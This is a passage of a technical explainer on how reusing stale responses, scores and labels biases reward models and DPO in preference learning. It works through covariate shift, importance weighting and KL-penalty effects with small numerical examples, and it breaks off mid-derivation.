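# Bias from Reusing Stale Samples in Preference and Reward Learning

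## How preference learning uses samples and how they go stale

Preference learning methods train a language model from comparisons. A person or another AI system picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training then makes the model more likely to give responses like the preferred one. Developers rely on comparisons because nobody can write a formula for a helpful or tactful answer, but most people can tell which of two answers is better. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

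The compared responses usually come from an earlier version of the model being trained. The model changes at every training step, while the stored responses, scores and labels stay the same. A stale sample is a stored response, score or label produced under a model or standard that has since changed. Training on stale samples can distort both the learned measure of quality and the model trained with it.

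### The RLHF loop

In reinforcement learning terms, a language model is a policy that assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The current policy is the model at the present training step.

RLHF starts from a model trained to imitate example answers through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The SFT model writes two responses to each of many prompts, and an evaluator marks the better response in each pair. We call the preferred response $y_w$ and the other $y_l$.

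To turn these choices into a number for each response, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends on the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

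Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent. A lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of two points gives 88 percent. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both changes nothing. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the model a useful approximation that often works well.

The reward model is a network that estimates these scores. It is typically a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the network's parameters. Developers fit it to the dataset of comparisons $D$ by minimising

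$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

A pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the preferred response scores one point higher than the other and 1.31 if it scores one point lower, so minimising the loss pushes the scores into the order the evaluators chose.

Reinforcement learning then trains the policy $\pi_\theta$ to earn a high score without moving far from a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model itself:

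$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The last term is the KL penalty. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution over responses is from another, in units called nats. Here it is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses from the current policy. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that has become 148 times as probable as it was under the reference policy (a log ratio of 5) loses half a point of reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few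 high-scoring answers. If the penalty is too weak, it can lead to overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

The reward-model loss averages over responses in the stored dataset, whereas the penalised objective averages over responses the current policy writes. This difference causes much of the trouble with stale samples. In OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe became standard, the reward model learned from comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. The policy then trained against that reward model on a separate set of 31,000 prompts.

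### DPO and the implicit reward

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Its starting point is that the penalised objective has an exact solution. For any reward $r$, the best policy is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

In words, the best policy takes the reference policy and multiplies up the responses with high reward. The divisor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is far too expensive. Taking logarithms and rearranging, however, expresses the reward through the policy:

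$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone, so it adds the same amount to both responses in a pair. Since the Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the gap, the term cancels. With the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi_r$, what remains of the reward is

$$h_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

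and the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

This is the reward-model loss with the explicit score replaced by the implicit reward $h_\theta$, which is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference policy's. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the other, the implicit rewards are $+0.069$ and $-0.069$, and the model's implied probability that an evaluator prefers $y_w$ is 53 percent.

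DPO trains on labeled pairs of responses and needs no new responses during training. Rafailov and colleagues outline a procedure that samples the pairs from the reference policy, but they expected many users to prefer an existing public dataset. If the model that generated such a dataset is unavailable, they advise first fine-tuning the reference policy on the preferred responses, to reduce its mismatch with that model.

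### Why developers reuse samples

Fresh human comparisons are expensive. At 2026 prices, Lambert puts one human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, against less than a cent for a judgment by an AI model. Buying 33,000 human comparisons at a dollar each after every update of a short run of 256 updates would cost about $8.4 million. The labels would also arrive far too late. Lambert's chapter *Preference Data*, in the same book, describes a small contract with a labelling company that costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks.

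AI judges remove most of the labelling cost, but generating the responses still takes time. A reasoning model may produce 10,000 to 100,000 tokens (word fragments) per answer, and most of the hardware can sit idle while a batch waits for one slow answer. A common remedy is asynchronous training, in which some processors generate responses while others update the model on finished ones. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot with 8 billion parameters about 40 percent faster this way than with synchronous training, with equal final quality as judged by GPT-4.

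By 2026 the practice had spread well beyond such trials, and *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as increasingly central to training at scale. Reuse can save samples as well as time. In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026), a method that trains on earlier responses needed fewer samples than GRPO, a widely used method that needs fresh ones, and matched or beat it on competition mathematics and code generation.

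### On-policy and off-policy, online and offline

The behaviour policy is the model that generated a set of responses. Data is on-policy if the behaviour policy is the current policy, and off-policy otherwise. Online and offline describe the training procedure. Online training draws new responses as it goes, while offline training uses only a fixed dataset. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) also keep these two distinctions separate in *Large Language Model Post-Training*.

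Varying one setting can produce most of the combinations. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used one copy of a model to write responses and another for training, and varied the number of updates $s$ between refreshes of the writing copy. With $s = 1$, every update uses responses from the latest model, so training is online and on-policy. If the writing copy is never refreshed, training is offline. With $s = 100$, training is still online because new responses keep arriving, but the data is off-policy, since the responses used in the hundredth update after a refresh come from a model that is 99 updates old.

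Asynchronous training also uses stale samples, even when the delay is as short as possible. In Noukhovitch and colleagues' system, the model generates responses at step $t$ while the training processors train on the responses from step $t-1$. They call this "online but off-policy". They also deliberately created larger delays by generating up to 64 small batches at once and then training on them in turn. The first update is exactly on-policy, and each later update uses responses that are one more update out of date.

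Offline data can differ greatly from what the model being trained would write, even at the first update. For Olmo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, the developers paired preferred responses from one of Alibaba's Qwen models with rejected responses from a much smaller Qwen model, so neither response in a pair came from Olmo itself.

Lambert notes that people who collect preference data also use "on-policy" more loosely, for responses from the current family of models. Comparisons between responses from last month's checkpoint would count as on-policy in this sense, but not in the strict one. Even the strict definition is hard to meet exactly in practice, because the software that generates text and the software that trains the model use different numerical routines. They can therefore assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when the parameters are identical.

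### Stale responses, stale scores and stale labels

A sample in preference learning has up to three parts that can go stale: the response text, a reward model's score, and an evaluator's label. They go stale for different reasons, and a developer can refresh one without changing the others.

A response is stale when the current policy differs from the one that generated it. Suppose a team on the six-week labelling contract retrains its model at the end of week two. Its first two deliveries compare responses from the old model. If the old model gave short answers and the new one gives long answers with headings, those comparisons provide little information about which of the new model's responses evaluators would prefer. The labels may still be correct for the texts that the evaluators read.

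A score is stale when it comes from a reward model that the developers have since replaced. Lambert describes an exercise in which a program writes answers to school mathematics problems, scores them with a reward model and saves the results for several later training runs. The saved scores remain usable only while the generation and scoring settings stay the same. Mixing old and new scores can produce wrong rankings even if the two reward models agree on every comparison, because the Bradley-Terry model determines only the differences between scores. Suppose the old model gives two responses 0.7 and 0.3, and the new one gives them 2.7 and 2.3. The models agree on the order and the margin, but a program that compares the better response's old score with the worse one's new score will rank 0.7 below 2.3 and get the order wrong.

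DPO users often compute the reference policy's probabilities once and save them, which cuts peak memory use by about half. The saved probabilities stay correct as long as the reference policy is fixed. In some of their runs, Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference policy along with the copy of the model that generates samples, so saved probabilities would become outdated at each update.

A label is stale when it follows a standard that the developers no longer hold. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on judgments by an AI evaluator, which compares two responses using a written principle from a document called a constitution. Anthropic has revised that document over time, and OpenAI has revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Suppose an old principle favoured refusing any question about drug doses and a new one favours a careful answer. A stored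 label that ranks the refusal higher is now wrong, even if the current policy would still generate both responses. Human labelling has the same problem on a smaller scale, because buyers narrow their goals during the first weeks of a contract and expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones.

### Importance weighting

If the only problem is that the responses came from another policy, there is an exact correction in principle. Let $\pi_b$ be the behaviour policy and $f(y)$ any quantity whose average under the current policy is of interest, such as a reward or a loss. Then

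$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[f(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_b}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_b(y\mid x)}\,f(y)\right]$$

The ratio is the importance weight. The identity holds because, when the average on the right is written as a sum, each term is both multiplied and divided by $\pi_b$, which cancels. The identity also has a support condition, which requires every response that the current policy can give to have nonzero probability under the behaviour policy.

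Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a short one with reward 1 and a long one with reward 3. The behaviour policy gives the short response 80 percent of the time, and the current policy gives it 40 percent. The true average reward of the current policy is $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 3 = 2.2$. A typical store of ten old responses holds eight short ones and two long ones, so its unweighted average reward is 1.4. The weights are $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$ for a short response and $0.6/0.2 = 3$ for a long one. The weighted average is $(8 \times 0.5 \times 1 + 2 \times 3 \times 3)/10 = 2.2$, the true value.

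Now suppose the behaviour policy never gave the long response. The store holds only short responses, each with weight 0.4, and the estimate is 0.4 however many there are. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that language models formally satisfy the support condition because they give every possible text a probability above zero. But a response with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly not appear in a dataset of 100,000 comparisons.

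The method also does not correct for stale labels. When Ackermann and colleagues derive the weight for a comparison, the probability that an evaluator prefers $y_w$ cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. This cancellation assumes that evaluators judge as they did before.

### Variance, bias and inconsistency

An estimate from data can go wrong in several ways that call for different remedies. Variance is how much the estimate scatters from one random draw of data to the next. Bias is the difference between the estimate's average over many draws and the true value.

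Some bias shrinks as data accumulates. Suppose evaluators prefer one response to another 80 percent of the time, and an analyst adds one imaginary vote to each side before computing the share. The estimate averages 74 percent with 8 real votes and 79.4 percent with 98. Other bias remains even with unlimited data, and an estimator that settles on a wrong value in this way is called inconsistent.

The example of the short and long responses shows how reducing one of these errors increases the other. The last column below gives the change in the estimate when one of the ten responses happens to be long instead of short.

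| Estimate of the current policy's average reward (truth: 2.2) | Value with unlimited data | Change from one response in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh responses, plain average | 2.2 | 0.20 |
| Stored responses, plain average | 1.4 | 0.20 |
| Stored responses, weighted | 2.2 | 0.85 |
| Stored responses, weights capped at 2 | 1.6 | 0.55 |

The plain average of stored responses varies little but is inconsistent, since adding a million more old responses would only bring it closer to 1.4. Weighting removes the inconsistency but makes the estimate about four times as sensitive to which responses happen to be drawn. The weights for whole language model responses can be far more extreme than 3, and Huang and colleagues found that in asynchronous training a few heavily weighted responses come to dominate the updates. Many training systems therefore cap the weights, which Lambert describes as accepting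 a small bias to bound the variance. In this example the bias is not so small, since the capped estimate settles at 1.6.

A larger archive of old comparisons reduces variance, which helps if variance is the main problem, but it does not remove inconsistency. Ackermann and colleagues argue that the standard RLHF loop is inconsistent from the second policy update onwards. Given unlimited comparisons between the SFT model's responses, the reward model's parameters converge to those that fit these responses best. If no parameters reproduce human preferences everywhere, the best parameters for the current policy's responses will generally be different.

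## Why a reward model trained on old responses misjudges new ones

A reward model can misjudge new responses even when every stored label is correct and the supply of stored comparisons is unlimited. The inconsistency that Ackermann and colleagues find in the standard RLHF loop follows in a few steps. Let $\pi_1$ be the SFT policy, which wrote the stored responses, and let $\mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\phi)$ be the average reward-model loss when a policy $\pi$ writes both responses in every pair. Fitting the reward model to the stored comparisons minimises an estimate of $\mathcal{L}_{\pi_1}$, so as the dataset grows the parameters approach

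$$\phi_{\text{old}} = \arg\min_{\phi}\, \mathcal{L}_{\pi_1}(\phi)$$

Reinforcement learning then changes the policy. Call it $\pi_i$ after some number of updates. The next update follows the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change of the policy's parameters raises the expected reward fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_i}\big[A_\phi(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

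The advantage $A_\phi$ is the reward of a response minus the policy's average reward on that prompt. Since the average runs over responses from $\pi_i$, the reward model has to be accurate on those responses. The parameters that fit them best are $\phi_{\text{new}} = \arg\min_\phi \mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\phi)$, and by the definition of a minimum

$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\phi_{\text{old}}) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\phi_{\text{new}})$$

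The two losses are equal at the first update, when $\pi_i$ is still $\pi_1$, but generally differ afterwards. Adding more old comparisons therefore doesn't correct a gradient computed with $\phi_{\text{old}}$, and more reinforcement learning only follows the wrong gradient further. The current policy generates every response at this stage, so the reinforcement learning is on-policy and only the reward model is out of date.

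Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the inputs a model receives in use have a different distribution from its training inputs, while the rule for labelling them stays the same. Here an input is a pair of responses and the label is the evaluator's choice. The lasting error also requires misspecification, which Ackermann and colleagues assume. A model is misspecified when no setting of $\phi$ reproduces the evaluators' true reward everywhere. If some setting did, it would minimise the loss on both old and new responses, and the inequality would become an equality at every update.

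Their paper also bounds the stale reward model's extra loss by the sum of two differences in loss, and argues that both stay positive even with unlimited data. If the reward model can represent the true reward, the two differences cancel exactly. The case for a permanent bias therefore depends entirely on the assumption that the model is misspecified, and the bound adds no further support.

### Three responses and one parameter

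Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with lengths 0, 1 and 2 and true rewards 0, 1 and 0.5. Evaluators choose between them as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The reward model can use only length, so $r_\phi(y) = \phi \times \text{length}(y)$. The old policy generates A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05, and the new policy with probabilities 0.05, 0.45 and 0.5.

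| Comparison | True probability | Reward model's probability | Share of pairs, old policy | Share of pairs, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B preferred to A | $\sigma(1) = 0.731$ | $\sigma(\phi)$ | 83% | 8% |
| C preferred to A | $\sigma(0.5) = 0.622$ | $\sigma(2\phi)$ | 9% | 9% |
| C preferred to B | $\sigma(-0.5) = 0.378$ | $\sigma(\phi)$ | 8% | 83% |

The shares leave out pairs of identical responses, which have no effect on the fit. With unlimited data, the best $\phi$ is the one at which the derivative of the average loss is zero:

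$$p_A p_B\,[\sigma(\phi) - 0.731] \;+\; 2\,p_A p_C\,[\sigma(2\phi) - 0.622] \;+\; p_B p_C\,[\sigma(\phi) - 0.378] \;=\; 0$$

Each bracket is the reward model's probability minus the true probability. The 2 appears because A and C differ by two units of length. Under the old policy, the three coefficients are 0.225, 0.05 and 0.0225, and the solution is $\phi \approx 0.68$. C then scores 1.36, B 0.68 and A 0, so C ranks first. Under the new policy, the coefficients are 0.0225, 0.05 and 0.225, the solution is $\phi \approx -0.19$, and A ranks first.

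B is the best response, but no value of $\phi$ ranks it above both A and C. A positive $\phi$ ranks the longest response first, a negative one ranks the shortest first, and zero ties all three. B usually beats both A and C, so comparisons with A, which is shorter, push $\phi$ up, and comparisons with C, which is longer, push it down. Which kind of comparison dominates depends on the policy.

Training the old policy against the reward model fitted to the old responses would produce the new policy, which is the exact solution of the penalised objective with $\phi = 0.68$ and a KL penalty of strength $\beta \approx 0.30$. The reward model orders 92 percent of the old policy's unequal pairs correctly but only 17 percent of the new policy's. Its average loss on the new pairs is 0.81, worse than the 0.69 it would get by assigning 50 percent to every pair.

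Refitting to the new policy's responses restores the accuracy to 83 percent, but a policy that fully followed the refitted scores would always give A, the worst response. The refit helps only near the policy that supplied its data. If developers refitted after every small update, and each update multiplied each response's probability by $e$ raised to a small multiple of its score, the policy would settle near (0.11, 0.55, 0.34), where $\phi$ is zero and further updates leave it unchanged. Its true reward there is 0.72, above the old policy's 0.475 but below the 1 that B alone would earn. Ackermann and colleagues likewise say that correcting the reward model at each step does not guarantee an optimal policy.

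### Flexible reward models and rare responses

If each response has its own free score, scores of 0, 1 and 0.5 reproduce all three probabilities in the table and so minimise the loss on every kind of pair. The mix of pairs then no longer matters, and both policies' comparisons lead to the same ranking, with B first.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a general version of this. When the model can represent the truth, ordinary unweighted fitting to old data is the best possible method up to a constant factor, and its excess loss on new inputs shrinks in proportion to

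$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\big(\mathcal{I}_{\text{new}}\,\mathcal{I}_{\text{old}}^{-1}\big)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of old samples. The Fisher information matrices $\mathcal{I}_{\text{old}}$ and $\mathcal{I}_{\text{new}}$ measure how much a typical old or new sample reveals about each parameter. In the three-response example with free scores, the numerator is 5.7 for the old policy's comparisons and 2 for fresh ones. The old comparisons are therefore worth roughly a third as much as new ones. That is a real cost, but more data can pay it. In the misspecified case, by contrast, Ge and colleagues show that unweighted fitting can settle on the wrong answer while a weighted fit settles on the right one.

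A flexible model can still misjudge responses that the old policy rarely gave, because it has little data on them. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with one good response of true reward 1 and two bad ones of true reward 0. The dataset compares the good response with one bad response a thousand times, and with the other only once. With probability 0.27, the bad response wins the single comparison. Raising that bad response's score then always lowers the loss, so a fully trained model gives it an infinite score, and a policy without a KL penalty chooses it every time.

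Enough data would fix this if the sampling distribution were fixed and covered every response. Zhu and colleagues therefore make the rare comparison rarer as the dataset grows, so that it makes up $1/n$ of a dataset of $n$ comparisons. They prove that for any $n$ above 500, there are such problems in which the fitted reward model's excess loss has at least a 9 percent chance of exceeding any chosen bound. Language models are arguably closer to this case than to the one with a fixed distribution, because the number of possible responses is far larger than any dataset.

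Misspecification and poor coverage can look identical, since in both cases the reward model does well on old responses and badly on new ones. One way to distinguish them is to add many more comparisons from the old policy. If accuracy on the new policy's responses keeps improving, the problem was poor coverage. If accuracy levels off below that of a model trained on new responses, misspecification is part of the problem.

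### How misspecified are large reward models?

Ge and colleagues argue that modern networks have enough parameters to come close to representing any true distribution. If so, the permanent bias should be small in practice. The best-known demonstrations of the bias do not test this, because their reward models are misspecified by design. Ackermann and colleagues' visual illustration fits a wavy reward surface with a reward network that has one hidden layer of four units. In their main language experiments, smaller models imitate a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters, which is meant to stand in for human judgment too complex to copy exactly. Their policies improved when they reweighted the old comparisons, which would be surprising if the reward models were well specified. But they also changed other parts of the training, so reweighting may not account for all of the improvement.

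Zhu and colleagues' language experiments suggest instead that the reward model has too little data. They trained reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters on labels from a 6-billion-parameter one, all tiny by the standards of 2026. After each pass over the data, their method replaces every label with a mixture of that label and the reward model's prediction, so labels on rarely compared pairs drift towards 50 percent. This adds no capacity and no information about new responses, yet the true reward kept rising where ordinary training had led to a decline. Much of the decline therefore came from overconfidence about sparse data, though Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias may have contributed.

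More recent measurements show that larger reward models do better, but the gains shrink as size grows. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compares reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family with ArmoRM, another reward model used as a stand-in for the ground truth. Agreement is 65 percent at 0.6 billion parameters, 69 percent at 1.7 billion, 71 percent at 4 billion and 72 percent at 8 billion. The remaining 28 percent disagreement at the largest size need not be strong evidence of misspecification, because two reward models can score answers by different criteria even if each has the capacity to represent the other's.

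In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept updating a reward model on the current policy's responses during reinforcement learning, without collecting new labels. Their method treats a response as good if its score exceeds the reward model's estimate of the policy's average score on that prompt, and as bad otherwise. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0 to 77.3 percent, and the resulting policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, rose from 51.7 to 54.2 percent. The gains fit the idea that a fixed reward model becomes less accurate as its policy changes, but they are modest and could come from misspecification, poor coverage or further training.

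Training on responses outside the stored data is not always harmful. *Policy Optimization in RLHF* reports experiments on synthetic decision problems in which policies did better when they trained on responses and prompts that were not in the preference data, because the reward model generalised well enough to score them usefully.

One kind of misspecification does not shrink as the network grows. The Bradley-Terry model assumes a single hidden score per response, and disagreement among evaluators can violate that assumption. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that in this case, given unlimited comparisons and a free score for every response, the fitted scores rank responses by their probability of beating a response drawn at random from the sampling policy. This ranking matches the Borda count, a voting rule, with each rival response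 weighted by how often the policy samples it.

For example, suppose 60 percent of evaluators rank three responses X > Y > Z, and the other 40 percent rank them Y > Z > X. Then X beats Y 60 percent of the time and beats Z 60 percent of the time, while Y always beats Z. If the sampling policy produces Z less than 20 percent of the time, X has the higher average win rate and the higher fitted score. If it produces Z more than 20 percent of the time, Y has both. The ranking of X and Y therefore depends on how often the old policy produced Z, even though the evaluators' preferences stay the same and the reward model has no capacity limit.

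Near-duplicates cause a similar distortion because ten paraphrases of one answer count as ten separate answers. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) had language models compare answers to a single prompt, with and without added near-copies, and trained neural reward models on the results. The near-copies changed the standard reward model significantly more than one trained with lower weights on similar answers. If a policy began writing the same answer in many wordings, the reward fitted to its answers would change in this way, even with fresh labels.

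A reward model's limited capacity can make its misjudgments worse. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem about reward models that are linear in fixed features of the text. Such a model can rank response A above response B even when every evaluator prefers B and the data include every evaluator's verdict on every pair. Because the model has few parameters, it mainly fits the differences that dominate the dataset and can get a unanimous but less influential comparison backwards. Later work extends the result to richer classes of reward model. These results prove that such mistakes can happen, but they don't establish how often a large network makes them.

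### Selection of overrated responses

Covariate shift would occur even if the policy changed for reasons unrelated to the reward. If developers fine-tuned their model to write more formally, for example, the reward model would make different errors on the formal responses, scoring some too high and some too low. Reinforcement learning, however, moves the policy towards high-scoring responses, and a response can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The reward model's errors on the new policy's responses therefore tend to be overestimates.

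This selection effect occurs even without stale data. Suppose a freshly trained reward model scores 100 new responses from the same policy that supplied its comparisons. Each score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors average zero over all responses, but the top-scoring response has an expected score of 3.55, split equally between quality and error. Its expected quality is therefore 1.77, about 0.7 below the 2.51 expected for the best of the 100 responses. Fresh comparisons on the selected responses would reveal which ones were overrated, but selection starts again as soon as training resumes against the refitted model.

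*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how selection and covariate shift combine. It models the reward as $\alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$, where $q$ is true acceptability and $s$ is a spurious feature that evaluators rewarded in the training data. If $s$ and $q$ are correlated in the old responses but not in the new ones, optimisation increases $s$ without increasing $q$. Length is such a feature in the three-response example, where longer responses are better on average under the old policy but worse under the new one.

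A low average error on old responses does little to prevent a reward model from misjudging new ones. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem using regret, the difference in true reward between the best policy and the one that training produces. According to Ackermann and colleagues' summary of the result, a reward model with a small training error can lead to a policy with large regret under distribution shift.

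Suppose the old policy gives response D once in a million times. D's true reward is −5, but the reward model gives it +5. The reward model correctly scores every other response at 0. Its average error over the old policy's responses is 0.00001, and a dataset of 33,000 comparisons has a 94 percent chance of not including D. The reward model would look almost perfect in any test on the old policy's responses, but a policy that maximises its scores would give D every time.

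### What the KL penalty repairs

The KL penalty limits how far the policy can exploit such errors. A policy that always gave response D would have a KL divergence of 13.8 nats, the natural logarithm of a million, which would subtract $13.8\beta$ from the penalised objective. With $\beta = 1$, this penalty outweighs the false reward of 5, and the best policy gives D only 0.015 percent of the time. With $\beta = 0.3$, the best policy gives D 95 percent of the time. Halpern and colleagues likewise note that when the penalty is weak, even a slight gap in reward between two responses can shift a great deal of probability.

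The penalty does not change the reward model, so it cannot correct a ranking. The exact solutions below are for the three-response example with the old fit of $\phi = 0.68$, at several penalty strengths.

| $\beta$ | Probabilities of A, B, C | True reward | True reward if the reward model were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32, 0.56, 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.11, 0.55, 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
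| 0.3 | 0.05, 0.46, 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.00, 0.01, 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Tuning $\beta$ raises the true reward to at most 0.72. A strong penalty also limits how much the policy improves where the reward model is right, as the last column shows. Finding the best $\beta$ requires some measure of true reward, which the developers lacked. Ackermann and colleagues improved the gold score of a 1-billion-parameter summarisation model by tuning $\beta$, but the score was higher when they also refitted the reward model. That comparison used a single training run per setting.

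If the reference policy wrote the comparisons and the current policy diverges from it by $K$ nats, Pinsker's inequality implies that the reward model's accuracy on pairs can change by at most $\sqrt{K}$. This bound is 10 percentage points at 0.01 nats, but it reaches 100 at 1 nat and guarantees nothing from there on. In the three-response example, the new policy is already 1.04 nats from the old one, and Ackermann and colleagues' summarisation runs extend to tens of nats.

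Even the small-divergence guarantee depends on where the comparisons came from. The penalty measures distance from the reference policy, but the reward model is most reliable near the behaviour policy. In the standard recipe, the SFT model is both. If developers instead train the reward model on a public dataset of responses from other models, a policy can stay very close to its reference and still produce responses unlike any the reward model was trained on.

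## What direct preference optimization learns from a fixed dataset

DPO depends on the stored responses more than RLHF does. RLHF computes its KL penalty on fresh responses from the current policy, but DPO uses the stored pairs both to learn the preferences and to keep the policy near its reference. The pairs become less effective at keeping the policy near its reference as its responses become less similar to those in the pairs.

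### Different policies with the same loss

For a stored pair, the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\rho_\theta)$, where $\rho_\theta$ is the log ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. A response's log ratio compares its probability under the policy with its probability under the reference policy, and equals its implicit reward divided by $\beta$, so

$$\rho_\theta = \frac{h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

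Nothing else about the policy affects the loss. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.1, and spreads the remaining 0.7 over unlabelled responses. The table compares the reference policy with three other policies at $\beta = 0.1$.

| Policy | Preferred | Rejected | Unlabelled | $\rho_\theta$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.693 |
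| Both responses ten times rarer | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Preferred up, rejected down | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.648 |
| Preferred 10 times rarer, rejected 100 times | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.979 | 2.30 | 0.585 |

The second policy has the same loss as the reference, although 0.27 of the probability has moved to unlabelled responses. The third behaves as the label seems to indicate it should. The fourth has an even lower loss but almost never produces either stored response.

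Like the DPO loss, the loss of an explicit reward model depends only on the difference between two responses' scores. Adding the same amount to every score of an explicit reward model changes neither the loss nor the best policy. In DPO, however, the scores are tied to probabilities that must add up to one. When both stored responses lose probability, the implicit reward of the unlabelled responses goes up on average, even though no evaluator has compared them. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows that even with unlimited comparisons, minimising the DPO loss determines the preference probabilities only for pairs that the behaviour policy can produce.

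### The penalty inside the loss

The derivation of DPO starts from an objective with a KL penalty, so the loss ought to contain some counterpart of that penalty. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, look for it by expanding the loss around $\rho_\theta = 0$, where training begins. They build on an analysis in *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024). For DPO, the expansion to second order is

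$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma(\beta\rho_\theta)\big] \approx \log 2 \;-\; \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\rho_\theta] \;+\; \frac{\beta^2}{8}\,\mathbb{E}[\rho_\theta^2]$$

The middle term rewards a wider gap in favour of the preferred response. The squared term penalises wide gaps in either direction, so it is the only term that could act as a KL penalty. Whether it does depends on which policy generated the responses.

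Let $u(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$ and $s(y) = \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$, leaving out the prompt. Swapping the two responses does not change $\rho_\theta^2$, so the labels drop out. If both responses come independently from a sampling policy $\mu$, and the gradient treats them as given, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \tfrac12\rho_\theta^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(u_1-u_2)(s_1-s_2)\big] = 2\Big(\mathbb{E}_\mu[u\,s] - \mathbb{E}_\mu[u]\;\mathbb{E}_\mu[s]\Big)$$

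Suppose first that $\mu$ is the current policy. The average of $s$ is then $\sum_y \pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta = \nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta = \nabla 1 = 0$, which leaves $2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[u\,s]$. The gradient of the KL divergence is

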